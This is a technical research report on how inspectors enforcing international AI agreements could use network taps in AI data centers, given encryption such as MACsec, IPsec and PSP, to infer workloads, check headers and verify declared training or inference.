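It is harder to tell whether Microsoft encrypts traffic inside its clusters. It uses MACsec between data centers, but its network documentation describes encryption between virtual machines as an option for customers who need it. Its AI chip, Maia 100, has an encryption engine for its Ethernet network. At the Hot Chips conference, Xu and Ramakrishnan (2024) listed AES-GCM support as part of the chip's custom protocol, which is similar to RoCE. This support doesn't show that Microsoft turns encryption on. Maia 100 also unusually uses the same Ethernet network for nearby and distant chips. This helps an inspector, because taps on that network could capture traffic that an NVIDIA rack would keep on NVLink. Its successor, Maia 200, also uses Ethernet but with a protocol called AI Transport Layer, which Lockwood, in *Maia 200*, thinks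 sounds like MRC.

Meta's announcement of MetaRoCE doesn't mention encryption, which is weak evidence that Meta leaves MetaRoCE traffic unencrypted. Meta engineers have worked on PSP for Linux, but Kicinski (2024), in *add basic PSP encryption for TCP connections*, wanted it mostly to replace TLS on TCP connections, so this work wouldn't protect RDMA between accelerators.

Oracle advertises encryption but doesn't give enough detail to show what a tap would see. *OCI redefines top-level AI performance with Zettascale10 and Acceleron* promises "line-rate encryption through and across the network" alongside its description of Oracle's RoCE fabric. It names no protocol, and the promise might cover storage and ordinary cloud traffic more than traffic between GPUs. Oracle made a similar promise in an October 2025 press release, again for customers in general.

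Many companies that build their own clusters start from NVIDIA's reference designs. The GB300 network design separates traffic with VLANs and doesn't mention encryption. In the two-rack version, GPU and storage traffic share physical switches, so the VLAN tag could help an inspector separate them unless MACsec hides the tag. NVIDIA's *Networking Infrastructure*, part of a design for government customers, lists IPsec and TLS encryption at full line rate among the features of BlueField cards, but doesn't present it as the default. The *Network Security For AI/HPC* article reports that operators use IPsec to protect RoCE but doesn't name any.

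The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than nacicankaya's. Links between chips within a rack or pod are probably mostly unencrypted, and so are many RoCEv2 clusters built from standard designs. But two of the largest cloud companies encrypt traffic between servers, so an inspector who planned for plaintext Ethernet would be unprepared for their clusters.

The encrypted share will probably grow. NVIDIA's confidential computing features keep data encrypted outside protected areas of the processors, and the company is extending them from individual chips to the links between chips. nacicankaya expects low-overhead encryption of RDMA in this way to require NVIDIA's Rubin generation or later. The protected hardware would hold the session keys, so even the operator couldn't decrypt the traffic for an inspector.

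## What can the remaining fields tell about the workload?

An inspector can use addresses, packet lengths and arrival times to build a traffic matrix, which has a row for each sender, a column for each receiver, and the number of bytes sent in each cell. During training most cells stay empty, and which ones fill depends on how the operator has split the model across machines. IPsec's transport mode and PSP leave enough readable to build this matrix. MACsec hides the addresses, but an inspector with taps on the servers' own cables can still measure how much each network card sends. No published study appears to have tried any of this on encrypted RDMA traffic from an AI cluster, so the evidence comes from calculations and from related kinds of traffic.

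### Rings, chains and all-to-all exchanges

In data-parallel training, several copies of the model each process a different part of the data. After every step, the copies average their gradients in an operation called all-reduce. A common method arranges the participants in a ring, where each one sends only to the next. Each row of the matrix then has one cell with heavy traffic, plus a little traffic for acknowledgements.

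Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different accelerators, which form a chain. Each stage sends its activations (intermediate results) to the next, and gradients come back the other way. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, calculate the size of the activations from the number of sequences, the tokens in each, the length of the vector that represents a token, and the bytes per number. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens, vectors of 8,192 numbers and 2 bytes per number:

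1 × 8,192 × 8,192 × 2 = 134,217,728 bytes, or 128 MiB

An inspector who measures 128 MiB can work out the product of vector length and sequence length but not either value alone, because a model with vectors half as long would send the same amount for a sequence twice as long.

Mixture-of-experts models add a third pattern. They contain many subnetworks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The experts are spread across different accelerators, so every accelerator in the group may send tokens to every other and get the results back. This all-to-all exchange fills a whole block of the matrix.

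Li and colleagues trained a 39-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs with two different layouts and got two visibly different matrices. They could calculate which cells would be filled, and with what volumes, from the model's architecture and the layout, without running the job. An inspector who already has the operator's declaration can therefore calculate the expected matrix and compare it with the tap's record, which is much easier than working out an unknown job from its traffic.

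The calculation works less well for mixture-of-experts models, because the router chooses experts during the run. The traffic is still partly regular. Li and colleagues found that each expert layer has four exchanges per batch, and that the last three repeat or reverse the first. They also saw the traffic become more even as training progressed. *Switching Efficiency* (2026) assumes even traffic within each group of experts, but *MixNet* (2025) measured Mixtral 8×7B in a production data center and found heavy traffic between only a few pairs of GPUs. An uneven block is therefore not evidence that the operator has declared the wrong kind of model.

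Engineers also change the exchange to suit the network. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a scheme in which each server first collects all the data from the others, discards what its own experts don't need, and does the all-to-all exchange internally. This raised training throughput by about 15% with experts spread over 16 devices. A tap between the servers would miss the all-to-all step, and because every server receives all the data, the traffic would no longer reveal which experts the router had chosen.

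### Training and inference

When a model is too large for one accelerator, inference can split it in the same ways as training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore doubts that traffic patterns within a server or pod can distinguish the two. Traffic between copies of the model differs more clearly, because copies in training have to average their gradients and copies answering users' requests have none to average.

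*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates this difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In training with 2-byte gradients and a 10-second step, a group of servers holding one copy of the model would exchange very roughly 100 GB/s with the other copies. For inference, a 72-GPU group would need only about 1 MB/s for its incoming and outgoing tokens. The inference estimate leaves out transfers of the KV cache, which can cause heavy traffic between servers even when no training is running.

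The direction of large transfers might help distinguish training from inference. Inference has no backward pass, so a pipeline carries large transfers only from earlier layers to later ones. In training, transfers of about the same size also go from later layers to earlier ones. An inspector can see the direction from the addresses under ESP's transport mode or PSP, or from separate byte counts for each direction of a server's cable under MACsec.

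### A ring of 16 endpoints

Suppose 16 network endpoints each hold 10 GB of gradients and average them in a ring. They divide the data into 16 pieces of 625 MB. In the first 15 rounds, each endpoint passes a piece to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers. After that, every endpoint holds one finished piece, and another 15 rounds pass the finished pieces around:

2 × 15 × 625 MB = 18.75 GB

Each endpoint sends this amount to one neighbor in every training step. Sending it takes at least 0.375 seconds at 400 Gb/s and requires about 4.6 million full-size packets.

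How much of the ring an inspector can see depends first on where the endpoints are. Suppose endpoints 1 to 8 are on one leaf switch and 9 to 16 are on another, with the ring running in numerical order. Fourteen of the 16 transfers then stay within a single leaf switch, and only those from 8 to 9 and from 16 to 1 cross the spine. In the gateway case, each group of eight is behind its own IPsec gateway.

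| Tap | Encryption | What the inspector can see in each step |
|---|---|---|
| Spine cable | MACsec | 18.75 GB if one of the two transfers uses that cable, no endpoints |
| Cable between the gateways | ESP tunnel | 18.75 GB each way, only the gateways' addresses |
| All spine cables | ESP transport | Two transfers of 18.75 GB, endpoints 8, 9, 16 and 1 |
| All spine cables | PSP, offset 0 | The same, possibly divided into connections by SPI |
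| All 16 server cables | MACsec | 16 cards that each send and receive 18.75 GB, but not who sends to whom |
| All 16 server cables | ESP transport or PSP | The whole ring, in order |

With MACsec on the spine or with the shared gateway, the inspector learns little more than the total traffic volume. A volume of 18.75 GB per step could come from a ring of any size, with gradients of between 9.4 GB (a very large ring) and 18.75 GB (a ring of two). This range is still useful because, with 2-byte numbers, it corresponds to between 4.7 and 9.4 billion parameters.

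However, these are the parameters in only one ring. If the operator has divided the model over 64 accelerators, there are 64 such rings, each averaging a different part of the model. With 10 GB in each ring, the model has 320 billion parameters, and an inspector who found only one ring would underestimate its size by a factor of 64.

When MACsec on the server cables hides the addresses, the inspector can still see that 16 cards start and stop together and send equal amounts of data. Byte counts can't show which of the 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, possible orders the cards would follow in a ring. That order hardly matters for an agreement that limits the size of training runs, because the inspector needs to know how many accelerators take part.

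### What losing the queue pair costs

For a single job, address pairs can distinguish most of the kinds of traffic that queue pairs would. An accelerator typically averages gradients with one set of partners and exchanges activations with another, so the two kinds of traffic already have different address pairs.

The inspector can misestimate the workload when two activities share a cell. Suppose a second job sends 3 GB per step between endpoints 3 and 4. The inspector could separate this from the ring's traffic if the queue pairs were readable. Otherwise, the inspector sees only the cell's total of 21.75 GB, which for a ring of 16 would imply 11.6 GB of gradients instead of 10 GB. Comparing the cell with the other 15 would expose the error in this case, but not if the second job used the same 16 cards.

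Queue pairs also help mark where one job ends and the next begins, because a restarted program normally sets up new ones. An inspector who can't read them has to look for a pause, a new SPI or a change in the traffic pattern. Separate PSP keys for each connection would restore most of this information.

### Inferring a job's layout from throughput

The most relevant field test is *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a system that Alibaba Cloud uses to find network faults on a cluster with more than 40,000 GPUs. To select which connections to test, the system needs the layout of each customer's job. Alibaba Cloud doesn't look inside its customers' software, and it rejected a method that records 5-tuples because that would have required modifying the RDMA software in their containers. SkeletonHunter instead infers the layout from the throughput of each network card, measured once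 a second.

The system converts each card's throughput into a frequency spectrum and groups cards with similar spectra. Cards that hold the same part of the model in different copies do the same work at the same time, so they should fall into one group. The groups must be nearly equal in size, their size must divide the total number of cards, and no group may contain two cards from the same server. If 512 cards fall into groups of eight, the job has eight copies of the model, each spread over 64 cards. The system identifies pipeline stages from timing, because an earlier stage's traffic bursts come before a later one's.

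In a 512-GPU example, each GPU needed to reach only nine others, which would fit seven counterparts in other copies of the model and two neighbors in the pipeline. Using the inferred layout, the system could drop more than 95% of its test connections. Between March and August 2024, it detected network faults with 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall, which is only indirect evidence that the inferred layouts were right. Liu and colleagues also warn that the method can fail when customers are debugging or use new kinds of parallelism.

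An inspector with taps on the server cables could collect the same data under MACsec, ESP or PSP, since frame lengths and arrival times are enough. Tap timestamps would be far more precise than the one-second averages, which reduced bursts near the full speed of the link to peaks of 15 Gb/s. But the grouping relies on Alibaba knowing which cards belong to which job. An inspector would have to get this information from the operator's declaration, or from the domain identifier if the cluster uses Ultra Ethernet's encryption with one domain per job.

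### Telling training from inference by counting bytes

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also ran an experiment on two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. They counted only bytes and packets. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model, the servers exchanged an average of 2 to 3 GB/s. Text inference with Llama 2 70B stayed far below 1 MB/s, and image generation peaked at about 700 KB/s. Loading a model before inference briefly exceeded 1 MB/s, so a fixed limit would need an exception for model loading.

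The gap is wide enough for a crude counter to detect. But the test was small, and running the text model on a single server by itself kept traffic off the link. The test therefore doesn't show how a large inference service that spreads one model over many servers would compare.

They also tried to evade detection with DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections. Each copy of the model trains on its own for many steps before the copies synchronize. With one synchronization every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The same interval on the 16-endpoint ring with 10-second steps would produce one 18.75 GB burst every 83 minutes. The average rate would fall from 1.9 GB/s to 3.75 MB/s, still above the 1 MB/s limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose.

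A tap that watches a cable only part of the time could easily miss such a burst. One design that nacicankaya describes connects a single processor to 256 fibers and watches one at a time, chosen at random. Readable counters can reveal traffic that the tap missed. If the inspector returns to a MACsec cable and finds that the packet number has risen by 4.6 million more than the declared traffic explains, a large transfer passed while the cable was unwatched. ESP's sequence number allows the same check, but PSP's timestamps don't.

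### Other evidence, and how encryption would affect it

Much of the research on recognizing neural networks from encrypted traffic concerns federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model and send their updates to a server. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) used packet sizes, directions and timing to distinguish convolutional from recurrent networks, and its best classifier made no errors. *FLARE* (2025) does something similar with encrypted Wi-Fi traffic, and *FLINT* (2026) uses only physical-layer signals from a 5G network. Choosing between two broad families of network is much easier than telling one large transformer from another. These results show that encryption doesn't hide everything about a model, but they are weak evidence about what an inspector could learn in a data center.

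Network engineers with access to the operator's software tend to use it. *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* (2025) combines flow data from switches with logs from a modified version of NCCL to match traffic to applications. By contrast, *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster for language-model development, used byte counters from the switches and could not assign the traffic to individual jobs.

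The table below shows whether an inspector could still get each study's data from a tap if the operator encrypted the traffic but didn't add padding or send at a constant rate.

| Study | Data used | MACsec | ESP transport | ESP between shared gateways | PSP, offset 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Throughput of each card | On server cables | Readable | Total only | Readable |
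| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Bytes and packets between servers | On server cables | Readable | Total only | Readable |
| *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* | Packet size, direction, timing | On server cables | Readable | Mixed with other traffic | Readable |
| *SAKURAONE* | Bytes through switches | Readable | Readable | Total only | Readable |
| *An End-to-End Assurance Framework for AI/ML Workloads in Datacenters* | Sampled packets, queue-pair counters, NCCL logs | Headers hidden | Addresses only | Gateway addresses only | Addresses only |

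The NCCL logs come from the operator's software, so no tap could supply them even on an unencrypted network.

One study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), ran ring all-reduce between GPUs with NVIDIA's confidential computing, which encrypts every message that leaves a processor package. It measured the slowdown but not what an observer could learn.

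Verifying a workload would be hard even if the traffic were unencrypted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open research challenge how to use all the data that accelerators exchange to verify that a cluster ran only the declared workload. A traffic matrix contains much less information. It can contradict a declaration, for example if a supposed inference cluster has a large gradient ring, but a matrix that matches the declaration doesn't prove that the operator trained the declared model on the declared data.

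### Packet spraying

Protocols such as MRC make it harder for an inspector with only a few taps to follow individual messages, but easier to estimate the traffic matrix.

On a leaf switch with 36 cables to the spine, a tap on one cable captures either all or none of the 18.75 GB transfer from endpoint 8 to endpoint 9 if the transfer is a single plain RoCEv2 connection. If the sender sprays packets evenly, each cable carries about 520 MB. As long as the addresses are readable, the inspector can then get a fair estimate of the total by measuring the transfer's traffic on any one cable and multiplying by 36. Under MACsec, the sprayed traffic of all the servers on the leaf blends together, which makes the burst from one transfer harder to pick out.

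The estimate is worse if the spraying is uneven, as it may be when switches avoid congested paths. Other schemes follow a fixed rule. In Themis, by Liu, Li and Chen (2025), the first switch chooses the path from the packet sequence number in the BTH. An inspector who knew the rule and could read the number would know which packets to expect on a cable. But the switch also has to read the number, so Themis wouldn't work with ESP, or with PSP at an offset of 0.

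### Shared servers and changing addresses

Total traffic reveals little about any one job when several jobs share the equipment. At *SAKURAONE*, traffic between one group of switches and its servers varied from 254.5 to 626.9 GB/s within a few seconds, partly because a second job was running on six other servers. An observer could separate these two jobs if the addresses were readable, but couldn't separate jobs that share a server and its address.

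In a cloud, the inspector also needs a record of who held each address and when, because an address that belonged to one customer's training job in the morning may belong to somebody else's by noon. More than half of the containers in Alibaba's cluster last less than an hour, and at peak times the company creates about 2,000 a minute. Each physical card can appear as up to 128 virtual ones.

Address translation, in which a device on the path replaces one IP address with another, could make many servers look like one. With RoCEv2, the device would also have to recompute the ICRC, which covers the IP addresses. It can't do this if the cards use ESP or PSP in transport mode, because the ICRC is then normally encrypted. The server could still translate addresses before encryption, and the inspector would then see valid addresses that don't match those in the job's own records.

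Repetition in the traffic helps with all of these problems. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) analyzed a trace from training an 18-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs. Flows in the trace competed for the same links 65,870 times, but in only 1,488 distinct patterns. *FlowPulse* (2025) uses similar regularity in each switch's load to detect faults, and in preliminary tests it found a single link that corrupted 1.5% of its packets. A short-lived job on a shared server would disturb this regularity but not hide it for long.

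### Traffic that stays on NVLink

The biggest gap in the matrix comes from traffic that never reaches Ethernet. Tensor parallelism splits each layer over several accelerators, which must combine their results several times per layer. Operators usually keep these accelerators within one server or rack because the exchange is so heavy. This exchange made up more than 99% of the total volume in Li and colleagues' measurements. *UB-Mesh* (2025) gives about 97% for a mixture-of-experts model with 2 trillion parameters, a figure that also includes traffic from a closely related method called sequence parallelism. An Ethernet tap would therefore often capture only a few percent of what the accelerators exchange.

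NVLink also changes what the remaining traffic looks like. When GPU 1 in one server has data for GPU 2 in another, the communication library often moves the data over NVLink to GPU 2 in the first server, which then sends it across the network. The tap would record GPU 2 as the sender. Servers can also add up their own GPUs' gradients before exchanging anything with other servers, so the 16 endpoints in the example could be 16 GPUs or 16 servers with eight GPUs each. The inspector needs the hardware inventory to know which.

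As racks grow, more traffic will stay inside them and be missing from the matrix. nacicankaya expects that a planned NVIDIA system with 576 GPUs in one NVLink network could by itself train what counted as a frontier model in April 2026, as could a Google TPU pod.

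## Can an inspector trust the fields that stay readable?

An inspector can trust a readable field only as far as something outside the packet confirms it. MACsec, ESP and PSP all attach an integrity check to each packet, but verifying it takes a key. The operator holds the keys at both ends, so the check protects the operator against outsiders but gives the inspector no assurance. Without keys, the inspector can still compare a header with the cable it appeared on, the records from other taps, and the number of bytes that passed. Matching an encrypted packet to a declared computation is harder, because someone must have kept the key.

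### What each integrity check covers

| Readable part of the packet | MACsec | ESP | PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC addresses | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Front IP header | Normally encrypted | Not covered | Not covered |
| UDP header in front of the security header | Does not apply | Not covered, if present | Not covered |
| SecTAG, ESP header or PSP header | Covered | Covered | Covered |
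| Bytes that an offset leaves readable | Covered | No offset | Covered |

ESP and PSP don't authenticate the IP header at the front of the packet, parts of which routers have to change. For example, each router lowers the time-to-live field (TTL) by one. Kent explains that IPsec also has a separate format, the Authentication Header, which authenticates as much of the IP header as possible. It can't fully protect fields that may change on the way.

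RoCEv2 partly closes this gap in transport mode, because its encrypted ICRC covers the IP addresses. If an outsider rewrote an address in transit, the receiving card would discard the packet. The ICRC does not cover the DSCP and ECN bits, so they have no protection.

PSP's outer UDP header has only the ordinary UDP checksum, according to Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh, and anyone who changes the header can recompute it. The checksum may even be missing, because PSP receivers must accept a checksum of zero and Linux already sends zero, as Zahka (2026) notes in *netdevsim*, a set of changes to Linux's simulated network card.

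### Why the check doesn't help the inspector

Chan (2024), in *Formal verification of the PSP Security Protocol*, used an automated prover to show that PSP keeps data confidential and authentic against an attacker who can read and alter everything on the network but doesn't have the keys. Chan also models more powerful attackers, such as a compromised device, and finds that they can defeat both guarantees. From the inspector's point of view, the operator is one of these more powerful attackers.

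Suppose the operator sends the 1 MiB write through PSP and leaves the queue pair number readable. The ICV guarantees that the receiving card gets the number the sending card put in the packet. It doesn't guarantee that this number is 275, or that 275 means what the inspector thinks it does. Fields that the operator chooses could mislead an inspector or carry hidden information, and the ICV would still be valid.

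If the inspector were given the key later, they could verify the ICV of a stored packet, which would confirm that the key was the right one. But anyone with the key, now including the inspector, can compute a valid ICV for any packet, so the evidence that a packet crossed a cable at a particular time would still be the tap's own signature and timestamp.

### What an inspector can check without keys

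The most reliable check is to compare a packet's addresses with the cable it travels on. If a tap sits on the cable to card 3, every packet from the card should have card 3's address as its source, and every packet to the card should have that address as its destination. nacicankaya considers the location of a wire stronger evidence than the addresses and ports in a packet. The operator should be able to explain any mismatch, which can have an innocent cause because virtual machines and tunnels have their own addresses. MACsec hides the IP addresses, so the inspector has only the cable's location.

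An inspector can check taps on the same path against one another. Under ESP and PSP, the encrypted part of a packet stays the same from one network card to the other, so its hash is the same at each tap. Under MACsec, each switch re-encrypts the packet, so hashes taken on two different cables won't match.

An inspector can also check the TTL. If the 1 MiB write leaves the sending card with a TTL of 64 and crosses three switches, it should have a TTL of 61 on the last cable. A value of 60 would mean that one more device had routed the packet. A device that only forwards frames by MAC address doesn't change the TTL, so this check would miss it.

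Sampling complicates these comparisons. If two taps each keep one packet in a hundred at random, only one packet in 10,000 appears in both logs. The taps can avoid this by selecting packets according to a hash of the encrypted part, mixed with a secret the operator doesn't know. Both taps then keep the same 1%, and the operator can't predict which packets they will be.

Volume is the hardest thing to misstate, because data can't cross a cable without taking up bytes on it. If a tap in the 16-endpoint ring measures 18.75 GB in a step, no more than that crossed the cable, whatever the headers contain. Any padding means the real amount was smaller. An upper limit is what the inspector needs to check a rule that caps the traffic between two groups of accelerators, such as the 1 MB/s limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose.

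An inspector can also detect a missing tap by comparing traffic volumes. A switch should send out as much data as it receives, apart from lost packets, copies and changes in header size. If an inspector taps all 72 cables of a leaf switch in NVIDIA's design and finds noticeably more data going in than coming out, the switch may have an undeclared cable.

| Readable field | What can confirm it without a key |
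|---|---|
| IP addresses | The server's cable, a second tap |
| TTL | The number of switches between two taps |
| Packet length | The tap's own measurement |
| Packet or sequence number | A frame count, if the tap captures everything |
| PSP timestamp | The tap's clock, apart from a constant difference |
| SPI | Only that it stays the same along the path |
| Queue pair, if readable | Only that it fits the sequence numbers and replies |
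| DSCP | Nothing |

The last three rows include the fields that would be most useful for separating one job's traffic from another's.

### Logging headers and hashes

In nacicankaya's scheme, where taps log headers and hashes, the operator answers a challenge by putting the matching data into a secure verification cluster. The cluster recomputes the hash and can rerun part of the declared work. The inspector learns the result of the check without seeing the data.

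The operator also gets some protection against the tap. A passive splitter on the tap's output gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else. The two sides therefore don't need a processor that both trust.

Storing headers is expensive. nacicankaya estimates that it roughly triples the inspector's storage compared with hashes alone. The PSP version of the 1 MiB write gives a similar figure: each packet needs 32 bytes for a hash and 58 for the readable headers up to the end of the PSP header, or 90 in total. At 400 Gb/s, a cable carries about 11.9 million full-size packets per second in each direction:

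11.9 million × 90 bytes ≈ 1.07 GB per second, or about 92 TB per day

The operator would have a harder task, since it would have to keep all the contents, which nacicankaya considers infeasible for traffic between accelerators. The operator could instead regenerate the data by rerunning the computation, but accelerators don't always reproduce their results exactly, and a single wrong bit changes the whole hash. One solution is to store the sampled data itself, so that the inspector can compare it with a rerun and allow for small numerical differences.

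nacicankaya considers a sampling rate of 0.01% for a unit of 256 GPUs, which comes to about 20 Gb/s at full load. Keeping all of it would take around 220 TB a day, so the taps would probably have to sample less or delete data once the inspector had checked it.

To make samples easier to place, nacicankaya suggests that the operator's software label each transfer with the job, the kind of data, the model layer and the training step. The operator also chooses these labels, but a rerun can test them, because it should produce different numbers if a label is false.

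### Hashes of encrypted packets

Encryption makes the hash harder to reproduce. In plaintext, the tap can hash just the 4,096-byte payload of a middle packet. Under ESP in transport mode, or PSP with nothing left readable, the payload is encrypted in one block with the inner UDP header, the BTH and the ICRC, so a tap without the key can only hash the whole block.

To reproduce the hash later, the operator has to rebuild the block exactly, which takes the payload, the key, the nonce, and that packet's queue pair and sequence number. The last two are in the RDMA headers, which the log would normally contain, but those headers are now encrypted and operators rarely keep them. Setting the PSP crypt offset past the RDMA headers would leave them unencrypted, so the log would contain them again.

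MACsec adds a further difficulty because it encrypts the IP header as it was on that cable. The operator would need to know the packet's TTL there and whether a switch had marked it for congestion. These fields have few possible values, so the verification cluster could try them all.

Most of this difficulty disappears if the tap stores the encrypted packet instead of a hash. The verification cluster decrypts the packet and reads its inner headers, so the operator has to supply only the key and any secret part of the nonce. This seems the better method for sampled traffic between accelerators.

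### What the operator has to keep

| Scheme | Nonce values that the tap can log | What the operator has to keep for decryption |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec, older suites | Packet number | Key and channel identifier |
| MACsec with XPN | Lower half of the packet number | Key, salt and the sender's short identifier |
| ESP with AES-GCM | IV | Key and 4-byte salt |
| PSP | SPI and initialization vector | Session key |

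The salt is a fixed value that goes into every nonce. With XPN, the verification cluster also needs the upper half of the packet number, which the tap can track by counting how often the lower half returns to zero.

Keys take up very little space compared with the traffic. Suppose a PSP card has 100 queue pairs with each of 1,000 other cards and a separate key for each direction, or 200,000 keys. A 32-byte key, a 4-byte SPI and a 16-byte IPv6 address add up to 52 bytes:

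200,000 × 52 bytes = 10.4 MB

If the operator replaced all of these keys every day, a year's worth would take up about 3.8 GB per card. The difficulty is saving them before the card discards the device key. According to the Linux kernel documentation, some cards may let the host request the key for any SPI. On such a card, the operator could wait for a challenge before requesting the key, but with daily replacement it would have at most two days to do so.

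Recorded MACsec traffic may be easier to decrypt than recorded IPsec traffic if the two ports share a fixed long-term key. The ports send each new traffic key in encrypted form, in frames that a tap can record. The long-term key is enough to decrypt those traffic keys, so it is the only key the operator has to keep. With IPsec's usual key exchange, a recording and a long-term key aren't enough, so one of the two machines has to save the traffic keys.

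How much a disclosed key reveals depends on the scheme. A PSP key may decrypt only one direction of a single connection, while an ESP key typically decrypts everything one card sent to another. The two ports of a MACsec link normally encrypt with the same key, so it decrypts all traffic in both directions on the cable until the next key change. An operator worried about trade secrets could therefore answer a challenge more easily under PSP. Once it has the key, Scapy can decrypt a captured PSP packet with a single command.

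### Keys sealed in protected hardware

All of this assumes that the operator's software can access the keys. nacicankaya distinguishes keys held by the host from keys held inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. The operator can save host-held keys and share them after a session ends. If a TEE creates temporary keys and discards them after use, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can recover them. The operator could still store the encrypted packets and reproduce their hashes, but nobody could read their contents.

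One remedy is to leave traffic on tapped cables unencrypted. This gives up the TEE's protection against a dishonest operator, although nacicankaya argues that taps at the edge of the data center could partly replace it by detecting stolen data on its way out. Another is to run the monitoring inside the TEE, where software could, for example, export each session key in a form that only the verification cluster can decrypt. The inspector would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which rival states may refuse to do. A tap could also take part in the connection and decrypt the traffic, but that adds complexity and probably delay.

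### Fingerprinting everything at the edge

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) works out the header-and-hash approach for traffic entering and leaving a data center. Cankaya also wrote nacicankaya's note. The paper's gateway hashes each packet's contents and sends only the hashes to the inspector. It also overwrites header fields that the operator could otherwise choose freely, using random numbers that the operator and the inspector generate together.

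In the paper's example of a challenge, each hash covers 150 Ethernet frames, each frame carries one output token, and two prompts produce answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash therefore covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The operator records this in a table so it can send the right prompts and answers to the verification cluster when the inspector picks that hash.

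Cankaya and colleagues assume that traffic from outside arrives encrypted and that the operator decrypts it just inside the building, where the gateway can hash plaintext. If the operator also encrypts internal connections end to end, the gateway hashes ciphertext and the operator stores the session keys with its records. The verification cluster decrypts the traffic after those keys are no longer in use. Cankaya and colleagues warn that the choice of keys could carry information and suggest generating the keys jointly too.

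Hashing ciphertext instead of plaintext would keep an inspector from working out short messages from their hashes, an advantage the paper doesn't discuss. If each hash covers one plaintext token from a vocabulary of 200,000, an inspector could hash every possible token in advance and look up the real one. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least 10 tokens in each message or hashing many frames together. If the hash covers ciphertext, the inspector would also have to guess the key, which isn't feasible.

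The paper leaves the network between accelerators to separate work, and several parts of its design would not carry over. One problem is the volume of traffic. By the paper's estimate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs sends out at most about 40 GB/s of answers, while a single 400 Gb/s network card can send 50 GB/s. Another problem is delay, because the gateway holds packets back to hide their exact timing. With the 10-millisecond window in the paper's example, the 1 MiB write could wait almost 500 times as long as it takes to send.

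Rewriting headers would also conflict with the integrity checks. A gateway without the key could change PSP's outer source port or DSCP field, but the receiving card would reject the packet if the gateway changed the SPI or initialization vector. Under MACsec, the gateway couldn't change anything from the MAC addresses to the ICV.

The gateway is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 Mb/s. They point to existing devices that do similar work at 100 Gb/s, but acknowledge that the complete system needs testing.

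### Sharing keys or leaving traffic unencrypted

Baker and colleagues want taps to log random samples of the data itself, ideally from every accelerator, including the low-level programs each accelerator runs. The inspector would rerun some of these programs on chips that both sides have secured, then check whether the samples fit the declared code. That check is still an open problem.

They conclude that taps are only useful if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the key. This is right for their goal of establishing exactly which computation a cluster ran, since encrypted samples can't be compared with a rerun. It is too broad in general, because even without a key a tap can measure traffic volumes and, under ESP's transport mode or PSP, usually record which servers communicate.

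For encrypted traffic, Baker and colleagues propose that the operator disclose keys only to chips that the operator supervises, so that the inspector can use the keys but not take them away. If the hardware won't release its keys, the operator would turn off confidential computing during regular operation. The operator could still turn it on for occasional tests on a small part of the cluster, because some of their other verification methods rely on it.
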